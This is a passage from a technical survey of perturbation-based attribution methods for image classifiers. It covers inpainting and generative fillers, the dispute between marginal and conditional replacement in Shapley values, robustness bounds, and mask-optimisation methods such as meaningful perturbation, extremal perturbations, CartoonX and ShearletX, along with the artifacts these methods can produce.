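Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional replacement on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. The marginal maps gave high relevance to many pixels that can be predicted well from their neighbours, while the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. They judged this by eye, and part of the difference follows from the definition of conditional replacement, under which a pixel counts only if the class depends on it and its value is hard to predict from its neighbours. A smooth area therefore receives less relevance even if the network relies on it, much as it does with a blurred baseline.

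The patch model can continue a texture, but it can hardly draw an eye or a wheel, because it predicts 100 hidden pixels from only 96 visible ones. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) argues that the same patch can mean different things in different scenes, which a model of local patches cannot take into account. The method is also slow. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 positions for the square, so ten samples at each require more than 460,000 runs of the classifier. One image took 20 minutes with AlexNet, the fastest of three networks, and 70 minutes with VGG, the slowest.

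### FIDO

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used generators that can fill many scattered holes at once. Their method, FIDO, doesn't test one region at a time. It searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's answer intact when a generator fills in everything else. Each pixel $u$ has a probability $\theta_u$ of staying visible, which starts at 0.5, and the search repeats four steps:

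1. Draw random masks $z$, in which pixel $u$ stays visible with probability $\theta_u$.
2. Have the generator produce a replacement $\hat x$ that fits the visible pixels, and combine the two as $z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat x$.
3. Run the classifier and compute the log-odds of the class.
4. Adjust the probabilities to raise the log-odds while keeping fewer pixels visible.

After 300 rounds, which take about a minute, the probabilities $\theta_u$ are the attribution map.

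Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fillers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using a ResNet. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. Localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels does not match the labelled object. For Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, they cropped each photograph to that box and enlarged the crop. The metric is lower when the box is small and the network still classifies the crop confidently.

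| Filler | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The last two fillers are trained generators. CA-GAN, the stronger one, had the best saliency metric but the worst localisation error. For comparison, a box over the central half of every photograph, which requires no attribution method, had a localisation error of 46.9% and a saliency metric of 0.414. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference between CA-GAN's two results to its compact maps, which mark a few decisive pixels rather than filling a box around the whole object.

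The generator may be responsible for some of that compactness. If it can redraw a goose's body from its head, the search needs to keep only the head, regardless of how the classifier uses the body. Agarwal and Nguyen found evidence of a similar effect in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They removed the backgrounds from 50 bird photographs, and the same generator filled the missing areas with misplaced feathers and beaks.

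Chang and colleagues also replaced pixels in the order given by each map and counted how many it took to lower the class's log-odds. FIDO with CA-GAN needed the fewest, but the test also used CA-GAN to fill the pixels, which may have favoured it. This overlap can't as easily explain why the nearby average and the autoencoder also beat mean colour, blur and random colours.

### Inpainting in occlusion, LIME and meaningful perturbation

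While Chang and colleagues compared fillers within one new method, Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter, a model that fills holes in images, to three older methods and compared the results with and without it. They used the inpainter DeepFill-v1, also called CA-GAN. Their test images were 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, with a ResNet-50 for each dataset.

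One photograph shows why the filler matters. The network assigned "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, but when LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003.

The table gives their ImageNet results. The Deletion score (lower is better) was computed by setting pixels to zero rather than by inpainting, so the maps made with inpainting did not gain an advantage from being tested with the same perturbation that produced them.

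| Method | Localisation error, usual filler | Localisation error, inpainter | Deletion score, usual filler | Deletion score, inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Meaningful perturbation, revised | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Inpainting improved every score, though most of the localisation gains were small. Occlusion's error went from slightly above to slightly below 39.7%, which is the error of a box around the entire photograph. Meaningful perturbation, which looks for the smallest region whose blurring removes the class, originally had an error of 29.35%. Agarwal and Nguyen simplified its search before adding the inpainter. The simpler search accounts for 4.95 points of the total improvement and the inpainter for 0.37.

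Their measurements of the network's responses are better evidence for inpainting. They moved a 53-by-53-pixel square around the area outside the object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The class probability changed by 0.09 on average when the square was grey and by 0.04 when the inpainter filled it. With grey filling, the network also assigned a fifth of 100,000 LIME images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood. With inpainting, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. This reduction in missingness bias made LIME more repeatable. Between runs with different random samples, the rank correlation of the maps rose from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 superpixels, and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150.

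They also tested how well each filler removes an object by filling the outlines of 1,000 birds and classifying the species with a different network, Inception-v3. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the originals, 26.4% on the blurred birds, 13.3% on the grey ones and 8.9% on the inpainted ones. Accuracy was lowest with random noise, at 4.4%, although noise looks nothing like a photograph. Low accuracy alone isn't enough to recommend a filler, because a filler can lower accuracy by disrupting the network as well as by removing the bird.

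### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, produce far more varied content than these older inpainters. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one, Stable Diffusion, to test maps from other methods. Stable Diffusion fills the patches that a map ranks highest with content guided towards the classifier's second-ranked class. If the classifier then switches to that class, the map had highlighted the pixels that decided between the two.

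This differs from conditional replacement as defined above because the new content has to fit a chosen class as well as the visible pixels. The method therefore explains why the classifier chose one class rather than another, as GANMEX does. It works only with classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. It also operates on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because the generator fills in isolated pixels poorly.

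### Two identical pixels

Better generators bring a method closer to true conditional replacement, but researchers disagree about whether that is the right goal. An example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the dispute. Suppose images have two pixels, which are both black (0) half the time and both white (1) the other half. The model uses only the first pixel, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The image to explain is white, so its output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the pixels.

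Marginal replacement fills in the first pixel without using the second pixel's value. The output is 0.5 with neither pixel visible, 1 with only the first visible, 0.5 with only the second visible, and 1 with both. Revealing the first pixel adds 0.5 whether it is revealed before or after the second, so its Shapley value is 0.5 and the second pixel's is 0.

With conditional replacement, if the second pixel is visible, the first is always filled in as white too. The output is then 1 whenever either pixel is visible. Whichever pixel is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

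Occlusion with conditional replacement gives yet another result, assigning zero to both pixels. Hiding either pixel alone does not change the output, because the filler restores white.

| Replacement | Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Occlusion or Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | Occlusion | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the only pixel the model uses gets zero attribution, which is an extreme case of prediction difference analysis giving low attribution to predictable pixels.

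### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they represent affect each other in the world. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set it and let the others vary as they normally do, which is marginal replacement. For example, setting the first pixel to white on a computer does not turn the second one white, so the second should keep its usual distribution. Lundberg and Lee had treated marginal replacement as a convenient approximation to the conditional version, but Janzing and colleagues consider it the correct choice and warn against "improving" SHAP by making it more conditional. In their tests on linear models, marginal replacement also came closer to the correct answer, which they took to be each coefficient times the feature's distance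 from its mean. Marginal replacement gives that value by definition, so these tests add little to the argument.

The best argument for conditional replacement is that it gives the same explanation for models that behave identically. In the example, a model that uses only the second pixel gives the same output as the original on every image that can occur, yet marginal replacement explains the two models in opposite ways. Frye and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to stop responding to changes in the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, presumably by relying on other entries correlated with sex. The importance of sex fell to zero under marginal replacement but stayed about the same under conditional replacement.

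Frye and colleagues add that marginal replacement gives wrong answers because it tests models on impossible inputs. They built artificial data with 20 features, in which an outlier is an example whose first five features disagree with the rest. A detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not have the five largest attributions. A quarter of the explanations were wrong with marginal replacement at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement caused errors because it mixes features from different examples, which creates new outliers.

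The central question is whether "the model" means a function defined on every possible input or its behaviour on real images. The two pixel models would give different outputs if a camera's first pixel failed, and conditional replacement hides which pixel a model uses from someone worried about such a failure. Many people want attribution maps to show what a network uses, and conditional replacement can fail at this too. Suppose that every wolf in a collection stands on snow, no other animal does, and a network uses only the wolf's pixels. When only the snow is visible, a good conditional filler draws a wolf, the output rises, and the snow gets credit even though the network ignores it. Frye and colleagues themselves prove that, for an ideal classifier, conditional Shapley values describe how well each feature predicts the label. The values then describe the data and would be the same for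 any other ideal classifier.

Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a catch-22. Marginal replacement makes a model extrapolate to inputs unlike those it was trained on, while conditional replacement makes the result depend on how many features are counted. If the images in the example had a third pixel identical to the other two, all three would receive equal credit, and the first pixel's would fall from 0.25 to 0.17 although the model had not changed. Photographs contain many near-duplicate pixels, so their resolution could affect the credit in the same way.

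Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. A person refused a loan wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be true to the model. When Chen and colleagues changed applicants' details to average values in order of importance, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model like theirs, because the marginal ranking puts first the details whose change to the average moves the output most. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug's action needs an explanation that is true to the data. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. But marginal replacement also found more of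 them when Chen and colleagues trained a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

They conclude that most explanations should be true to the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) starts from different assumptions but also supports marginal replacement for photographs. It uses causal relationships among the features, and its values equal the marginal ones when two features share a common cause. Pixels fit that description, because they don't cause one another but depend on the same objects in the scene. In practice, however, marginal replacement turns photographs into splices, and a network's response to those may reveal little about how it handles real images. Using an inpainter to avoid splices produces more natural inputs, but also introduces the credit-sharing that comes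 with conditional replacement.

### Robustness to changes in the image and the model

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how much attributions can change when the image or the model changes slightly. For Shapley values of $d$ features, their bound for two images $x$ and $\tilde x$ is

$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f, \tilde x) \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)\,\lVert x - \tilde x \rVert$$

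Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change, $B$ is the largest size of the output (1 for probabilities), and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the hidden features changes with the visible ones. The term $2BM$ appears only for conditional replacement, such as inpainting, where a slight change in the visible pixels can alter the fill. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, the bracket contains just $L$, because the fill does not depend on the visible pixels.

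Conditional replacement has the advantage when the model changes. For two models $f$ and $\tilde f$,

$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(\tilde f, x) \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\max \lvert f - \tilde f \rvert$$

The maximum covers only realistic inputs with conditional replacement, but with a baseline or marginal replacement it covers all inputs, including those on which nobody would run the model. This generalizes the census result. Two models that agree on all real data must have the same conditional attributions, but their marginal attributions can differ greatly.

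Lin and colleagues confirmed both patterns on artificial data with four features. Two models had the same coefficients except that one used the first feature and the other used the second. When those features were identical, the conditional attributions of the two models hardly differed, while the baseline and marginal ones differed a lot. The gap narrowed as the features became less correlated. When they changed the input instead of the model, the conditional attributions shifted the most.

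The bounds describe the worst case and are often much larger than the changes that occur. For normally distributed data, the estimate of $M$ is infinite when features are identical, which makes the first bound uninformative, and neighbouring pixels are close to identical. The theorems also assume exact conditional averages, which no inpainter produces. Lin and colleagues tested conditional replacement only on the artificial data and on measurements of white wine. For images they used fixed baselines, partly because the alternatives require more computation.

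### Errors that realistic filler introduces

Realistic filler can put back what the mask removed. When a square covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car. Low credit for the covered part may be the correct conditional answer if the rest of the car determines what was there, but it's an error if other contents were also likely. Suppose a gap would contain a wheel half the time, giving an output of 0.9, and a plain wall otherwise, giving 0.3. The conditional average is 0.6, but Agarwal and Nguyen's version of occlusion fills each gap only once, so it would record either 0.9 or 0.3.

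Restoration also makes it hard to judge an inpainter by the classifier's confidence. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and found that the class probability stayed highest when the two trained generators filled them in. They took this as a sign of quality, since hiding random pixels should not remove the object. But the probability would also stay high if the generators were redrawing missing parts of the object.

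The opposite error is to add something new. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* fills at most 50% of an image because, above that, Stable Diffusion often produced the second-ranked class simply by adding another object. If an attribution method did this, the new object could lower the probability of the original class, and the map would credit the pixels underneath it. Green filler that suggests grass causes the same problem, but a reader checking the altered images is more likely to notice a green square than a believable extra dog.

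The quality of the map also depends on how well the second model fills masked regions. Inpainting made LIME's maps more repeatable mainly for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, which are also the images that DeepFill-v1 fills well. For many birds and medium-sized objects, filling with plain grey gave more repeatable maps. In examples of these failures, the classifier still gave the class a high probability after inpainting, whatever LIME had hidden. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be no better than its generator, though they expect generators to improve.

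Frye and colleagues train a second network to predict the classifier's output directly from the visible pixels, which approximates the conditional average without generating any pixels. On handwritten digits, this network's mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for a generator and 0.045 for marginal splices. Each classifier needs its own such network, whereas one generator can work with many classifiers. The second network's errors also affect the attribution map.

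There is no agreed way to choose among such models. *shapiq* (2024), a software package for Shapley values, cites a comparison of conditional methods on tabular data that found no clear winner. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) includes two learned fillers of different strength in its tests on motion sequences, but describes conditional fillers as imperfect because they depend on training or on assumptions about the data.

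Inpainting is faster than prediction difference analysis but much slower than painting a square grey. DeepFill-v1 took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. At that rate, inpainting adds more than three minutes to a standard LIME run of 1,000 images, and over 14 minutes to Agarwal and Nguyen's version of occlusion, which uses 4,356 positions. Averaging over ten fillings of each gap, as the conditional formula would require, raises the time added to occlusion to more than two hours for one photograph.

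## Learned masks and the patterns they exploit

Occlusion, LIME and RISE choose which regions to hide without regard to how the network responds. Other methods search for a mask. They start with a rough one, compute how the network's output would change if each part of the mask changed slightly, adjust the mask, and repeat this hundreds of times. The result is a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, or one that is enough to preserve it. FIDO searches this way and fills the hidden regions with generated content. With simpler fillers, the search can end in a pattern that causes a wrong prediction even though the object is still in place.

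### Meaningful perturbation

This line of work began with Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. With $m(u)$ as the mask's value at pixel $u$, they used three replacement rules to produce the altered image $\tilde{x}_m$:

$$\tilde{x}_m(u) = \begin{cases} m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu & \text{constant} \\ m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u) & \text{noise} \\ \text{blur of } x \text{ at } u \text{ with width } \sigma_0\,(1-m(u)) & \text{blur} \end{cases}$$

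Here $\mu$ is an average colour, $\eta(u)$ is random noise drawn separately for each pixel, and $\sigma_0$ is the width of the strongest blur, 10 pixels. At a mask value of 0.5, the constant rule mixes the pixel equally with the average colour, and the blur rule applies a blur 5 pixels wide.

In what Fong and Vedaldi call the deletion game, the program looks for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda \sum_u \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr) + f_c(\tilde{x}_m)$$

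The first term is the amount of the image deleted, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The second is the network's probability for class $c$ on the altered image. A good mask deletes little and lowers the probability a lot. The preservation game instead minimises $\lambda \sum_u m(u) - f_c(\tilde{x}_m)$, which keeps as little of the image as possible while keeping the probability high. Because the search adjusts the whole mask at once, it can find parts that matter only together, such as a pair of eyes, which occlusion would cover one at a time.

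### Why the search finds artifacts

The objective does not require the mask to cover the object. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a pole a probability of 0.9 for "pole". A mask that deletes the pole covers 10% of the image and lowers the probability to 0.1. A mask made of a few thin marks in the sky covers 2% and lowers it to 0.05. The second mask scores better on both terms, so it is the better solution at any value of $\lambda$, even though it leaves the pole visible.

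Fong and Vedaldi show two real cases, both from photographs that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly with high confidence. In the first, they used all three fillers together and searched for a mask that lowered the network's top five classes, which produced structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In the second, they used only the constant filler, and the mask added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky instead of deleting a pole.

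A green square that suggests grass misleads a network by accident, but an optimised mask is more dangerous because the program tries one pattern after another and keeps whatever lowers the score. Most of these patterns are far out-of-distribution. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) gives the same reason for the unnatural pictures produced by optimising an image to activate a neuron.

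Constant and noise fillers make artifacts easier to produce than blur does. A mask for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 50,176 values, so with a constant filler it can form almost any shape in a colour that contrasts with its surroundings. Blur only averages nearby colours, which limits the contrast a mask can create, but a mask can still produce artifacts by alternating between sharp and blurred pixels.

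### Coarse masks, smoothness and jitter

Fong and Vedaldi's defences restrict what the mask can draw. The revised objective is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\tilde{x}_{M,\tau})\bigr]$$

where $M$ is an enlarged copy of a coarse mask $m$, $\nabla m$ is the difference between neighbouring mask values, and $\tau$ is a small random shift between the mask and the photograph.

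The coarse mask has 28 by 28 cells, so the search adjusts 784 values instead of one for each of the image's 50,176 pixels. The program then enlarges the mask eightfold in each dimension and blurs it. The resulting mask can't form swirls a few pixels wide, but it also can't closely match the shape of a thin object. To delete a pole, for example, it must also delete some of the sky on either side.

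The middle term, the total-variation penalty, penalises differences between neighbouring cells. In Fong and Vedaldi's default settings, $\lambda_1$ is 0.0001, $\lambda_2$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 3. Deleting one isolated cell therefore adds 0.0001 to the objective for its area and 0.04 for its four borders. Twenty-five such cells would add about 1, which is the most a probability can fall, so scattering that many deletions cannot lower the objective. The exponent $\beta$ also favours gradual borders in the mask, whatever the outline of the object. A jump from 0 to 1 in a single step adds 1 before multiplying by $\lambda_2$, whereas four steps of 0.25 add $4 \times 0.25^3$, or about 0.06, which is one-sixteenth as much.

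The random shift, or jitter, moves the mask by up to 3 pixels during the search, so a pattern that works only in an exact position loses its effect on average. Jitter also makes the mask less precise, because it weakens the effect of masking a real feature that must be covered exactly.

The search begins with a disc in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the class. Fong and Vedaldi softened the disc's edge to avoid triggering artifacts, according to their supplementary materials.

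To test their masks, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, converted them to black and white, and applied them to 5,000 photographs. The class probability fell quickly whether the masked region was filled with a constant, noise or blur, even though the masks had been found using blur. A delicate pattern would probably lose its effect under these changes, so the result is good evidence that the masks cover regions that matter. It is weaker evidence that these are the smallest such regions, because a mask much larger than necessary would also lower the probability.

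Even with the defences, the masks reveal unusual patterns already in the image. A classifier could tell masks for adversarial images from masks for ordinary photographs 93.6% of the time. Applying a mask to its adversarial image also restored the network's original answer in 41% of cases.

The restrictions produce the worst masks for small objects. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the mask's strongest point fell on the right object 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for simple occlusion with blurred discs. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the poor masks for small objects to the area and smoothness penalties. They also found that the preservation game gave worse maps than the deletion game. Most images contain some evidence that a mask can delete, but if the network's probability is already low, it may be hard to raise it without introducing artifacts.

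### Extremal perturbations

The penalties created a new problem, since the mask now depended on their weights. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that probability, area and smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. Their method fixes the area in advance:

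1. Choose an area $a$, such as 10% of the image.
2. Build the mask from a coarse grid. Each grid point becomes a soft disc, and each pixel takes the highest value among the discs that reach it.
3. Blur everything outside the mask and compute the class score.
4. Sort the mask's values and compare them with a list in which 90% are 0 and 10% are 1. Penalise the difference heavily.
5. Adjust the grid to raise the score, and repeat 1,600 times.
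6. Do the same for other areas, and report the smallest one whose score is at least as high as that of the complete photograph.

Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, which turns a small group of ones grey. Taking the highest value in the second step instead keeps every 1 at 1. Fong and colleagues proved that the resulting mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the edge of a single disc.

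This guarantee keeps out swirls and speckles, but it also makes every mask a union of soft discs. A round blob on a dog's face shows roughly where the evidence is, but its roundness is not evidence about the network. The area penalty adds to the effect. According to Fong and colleagues' supplementary materials, it favours masks with short borders, because the soft border always contains some intermediate values, which prevent the sorted values from matching the list exactly.

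The same materials compare the new masks with those from 2017 on 60 photographs. The older masks always formed one connected piece, even when the photograph contained several objects of the class, while the new ones could mark separate objects. Some of the older masks were also speckled or entirely off the object. Part of the difference between the old and new masks may come from the networks, since each method ran on a different one.

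*Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits the fixed area with removing the sensitivity to $\lambda$. Fong and colleagues go further and say they removed all tunable settings from the optimisation, but users must still choose the disc width, the blur strength and the list of areas. A fixed area can also be too large. If the evidence fills 3% of the image and the smallest area on the list is 5%, the mask must also include pixels that aren't evidence.

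One of their examples shows how hard a high score is to interpret. The network gave "porcupine" a higher score when about 15% of a porcupine photograph was visible and the rest blurred than when it saw the whole photograph. The hidden part may have contained evidence against the class, or the combination of a sharp patch and blurred surroundings may itself have raised the score. Fong and colleagues also tested whether larger masks always score at least as high as smaller ones. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, which they take as a sign that the network accumulates evidence steadily. However, the test covered only areas below the smallest sufficient one. With their usual list of areas, a photograph that needed only 5% or 10% of its area visible had no pair of smaller masks to compare, so it passed automatically.

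### CartoonX

Smooth masks work poorly when relevant and irrelevant details lie close together, such as the strings of a harp and the child playing it. One response is to drop the smoothness penalty and mask the image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. Wavelets are small wave-like patterns of different sizes, positions and orientations. Any image can be written as a sum of wavelets, and each coefficient is a number that measures how strongly one of them is present.

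CartoonX, introduced by Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, gives each coefficient a mask value $s_i$ from 0 to 1. If $h$ is the list of coefficients and $W^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into an image, the program minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[d\bigl(f(x),\, f(W^{-1}(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v))\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

The first term is the change in the network's output when noise $v$ replaces the unselected coefficients. The noise has the same mean and spread as the photograph's coefficients of that size. The second term limits how many coefficients are selected. The explanation is a greyscale image built from the selected coefficients.

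*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) uses wavelets because the same search over pixels produces jittery masks of scattered pixels, whereas a few wavelets add up to a picture of smooth areas with some clear edges, like a cartoon.

That look comes from the representation. One coarse coefficient can fill a patch about 32 pixels wide with a smooth tone, while reproducing every detail in the patch takes about a thousand. Kolek and colleagues therefore warn that blurry areas need few coefficients and fine details need many. A detail that survives probably mattered to the network, but one that disappears may still have contributed, just not enough to justify the coefficients it needs. They also say that the result is an image sufficient for the classification and should not be read as a map of important pixels.

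Two settings visibly changed the explanations. Haar wavelets, which are made of rectangular steps, produced images made up of large square blocks, while the other wavelets gave results similar to one another. Replacing coefficients with zero instead of noise made the explanations much less meaningful.

CartoonX's most striking examples are of misclassified images. MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network, classified a picture of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX image the man seems to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates diapers with babies and babies with that pose. But the search was designed to preserve the "diaper" classification, and it may have removed the details that made the dog look like a dog, so the baby could be a product of the deletion. Testing the network on photographs of people holding other things in the same pose would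 help to decide between these explanations.

### ShearletX and a measure of artifacts

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, replaced wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and come in more orientations. Long, thin patterns can represent a curved edge with fewer coefficients. They also added a penalty to remove the ambiguous blurry areas in CartoonX. Their method, ShearletX, maximises

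$$\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[f_c\bigl(S^{-1}(m \odot S(x) + (1-m) \odot u)\bigr)\bigr] - \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 \lVert S^{-1}(m \odot S(x)) \rVert_1$$

where $S$ turns an image into shearlet coefficients and $u$ is noise. The first penalty limits the number of coefficients. The second adds up the pixel values of the explanation, so a smooth area survives only if the network needs it. If black is stored as zero, this second penalty also treats colours unequally: keeping a white area is expensive and keeping a black one is free. Deleted areas appear black too, so a reader can't distinguish them from black parts of the object that the method kept.

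Kolek and colleagues define an explanation artifact as an edge in the explanation that is not in the photograph. They prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create such edges in a continuous image. Where an image is smooth, its coefficients shrink very quickly as the shearlets get finer. Multiplying them by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them larger, so the image stays smooth there. A similar proof covers wavelets.

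The theorem is about continuous images, which digital images only approximate. It also applies only to the finished explanation, in which the deleted coefficients are zero. During the search, the network receives images with noise in place of those coefficients, and noise can create edges.

They measured artifacts in practice with a hallucination score:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph}}{\text{edge pixels in the photograph}}$$

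If a photograph has 10,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 100 new ones, the score is 0.01, and few artificial edges are visible at that level. A second measure, the conciseness-preciseness score, divides the share of the class probability kept after masking by the share of the image's information kept. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. Kolek and colleagues measured information in three ways.

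The comparison included four methods and used 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18. WaveletX is CartoonX with the new penalty, and the smooth pixel masks are extremal perturbations set to 20% of the image area.

| Mask | Artificial edges | Conciseness-preciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no smoothness constraint | Extremely many | Highest on one of the three versions |
| Pixels, smooth | Almost none | Below ShearletX on all three |
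| Wavelets (WaveletX) | Few | Below ShearletX on all three |
| Shearlets (ShearletX) | Few, slightly fewer than WaveletX | High on all three |

The first row confirms that artifacts are a general problem, not one limited to Fong and Vedaldi's two pictures. In one example, an unconstrained pixel mask drew a new barn over a photograph of a barn, so the network's probability for "barn" depended partly on a building that was not in the original photograph. The conciseness-preciseness score is therefore not enough by itself, since a method can score well by adding evidence that the original image does not contain.

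ShearletX's advantage over smooth masks is less certain than it appears in the table. Two versions of the score measure information much as ShearletX's penalties do, so they reward nearly the same quantity that it optimises. The smooth masks also had to keep 20% of every photograph, however little the network needed, though Kolek and colleagues found consistent results with 5% and 10%. The pictures are better evidence of what the method adds. On the photograph of the harp, ShearletX was the only one of the seven methods compared that kept the harp and dropped the child.

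The hallucination score detects only new edges. A mask that removes some edges and keeps others can still make one object look like another, as may have happened with the dog and the baby. Kolek and colleagues' examples of hangers classified as a crab and a football classified as an iron raise the same question. ShearletX can also distort colours that don't matter to the classification, and it favours outlines because shearlets can represent them with few coefficients. It takes 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for smooth masks and 0.3 for integrated gradients.

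### Attributions for wavelets

Other researchers use wavelets without searching for a mask. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) hides random regions of the wavelet transform and computes Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output is due to each region, alone or in combination with others. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, avoid masks by computing gradients with respect to the wavelet coefficients. In a picture of an elephant, where a pixel map would only have highlighted the trunk and ears, their method shows separately that the network used the fine texture, the contours and the coarse edges of those parts.

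They also apply integrated gradients to the wavelet coefficients, often with a baseline of zero for each one. Because the wavelet transform is linear, fading all the coefficients in from zero gives the network the same images as fading the pixels in from zero. The attributions therefore have the same sum as with a zero baseline in pixels, and only the way that sum is divided changes.

The first and third pixels of the earlier three-pixel example have values 0 and 1, and the score is $3(1 - x_1) + x_3$. The simplest wavelet transform replaces them with their average, $a = 0.5$, and half their difference, $d = 0.5$. In these terms the score is $3 - 2a + 4d$.

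| Features | First attribution | Second attribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | $x_1$: 0 | $x_3$: 1 | 1 |
| Wavelets | Average: −1 | Contrast: 2 | 1 |

The black pixel gets no credit in the pixel version, but its darkness contributes to the contrast in the wavelet version. This helps only near edges. Inside a large black area, the average and the contrast are both zero, so the area still gets no credit. Kasmi and colleagues acknowledge that the type of wavelet determines which structures the map highlights.

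### Masks from a small network

Extremal perturbations runs a new search for each mask area, so the 10% mask may mark a different part of the image from the 5% mask. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) trains one small network to produce the masks for all areas. The network is an implicit neural representation, which stores a picture as a function that takes the coordinates of a point and returns the value there. This one also takes the desired area as an input, and the mask expands gradually as the area grows. The mask still passes through a smoothing filter like the one in extremal perturbations, and this filter produces the blobs in both methods.

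On 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed outlines, 68% of the average mask lay inside the object, compared with 63% for extremal perturbations. On a second collection, the figures were 44% and 46%, not a significant difference. These figures measure how well the masks match outlines drawn by people, not how faithful they are to the model.

Byra and Skibbe repeated the training with different random starting weights and sometimes obtained masks that did not overlap at all, though each looked plausible. A single mask therefore shows one sufficient region but can't show that the rest of the image is unnecessary.

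Byra and Skibbe searched for several explanations by penalising each new mask for overlapping with the earlier ones. For a photograph of a boat, the first masks covered parts of the boat and later ones covered the sky and water. The average share of the mask inside the object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third. They conclude that networks also associate a class with its usual surroundings. That is plausible for boats, but less genuine evidence remains for each new mask to cover, so later masks are more likely to be artifacts. Applying them with a different filler would be a useful check.

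### Recent designs

Newer methods still need restrictions on the mask. *SSplain* (2025), designed for retinal images, limits the number of pixels it keeps and encourages smoothness so that the blood vessels it marks are continuous. To prevent fuzzy borders, *EXP-CAM* (2025) combines a total-variation penalty with a penalty on $m - m^2$, which is zero only when a mask value is 0 or 1. It also fills the background with random noise and requires the network to make the same prediction, so that the mask can't depend on one particular background.

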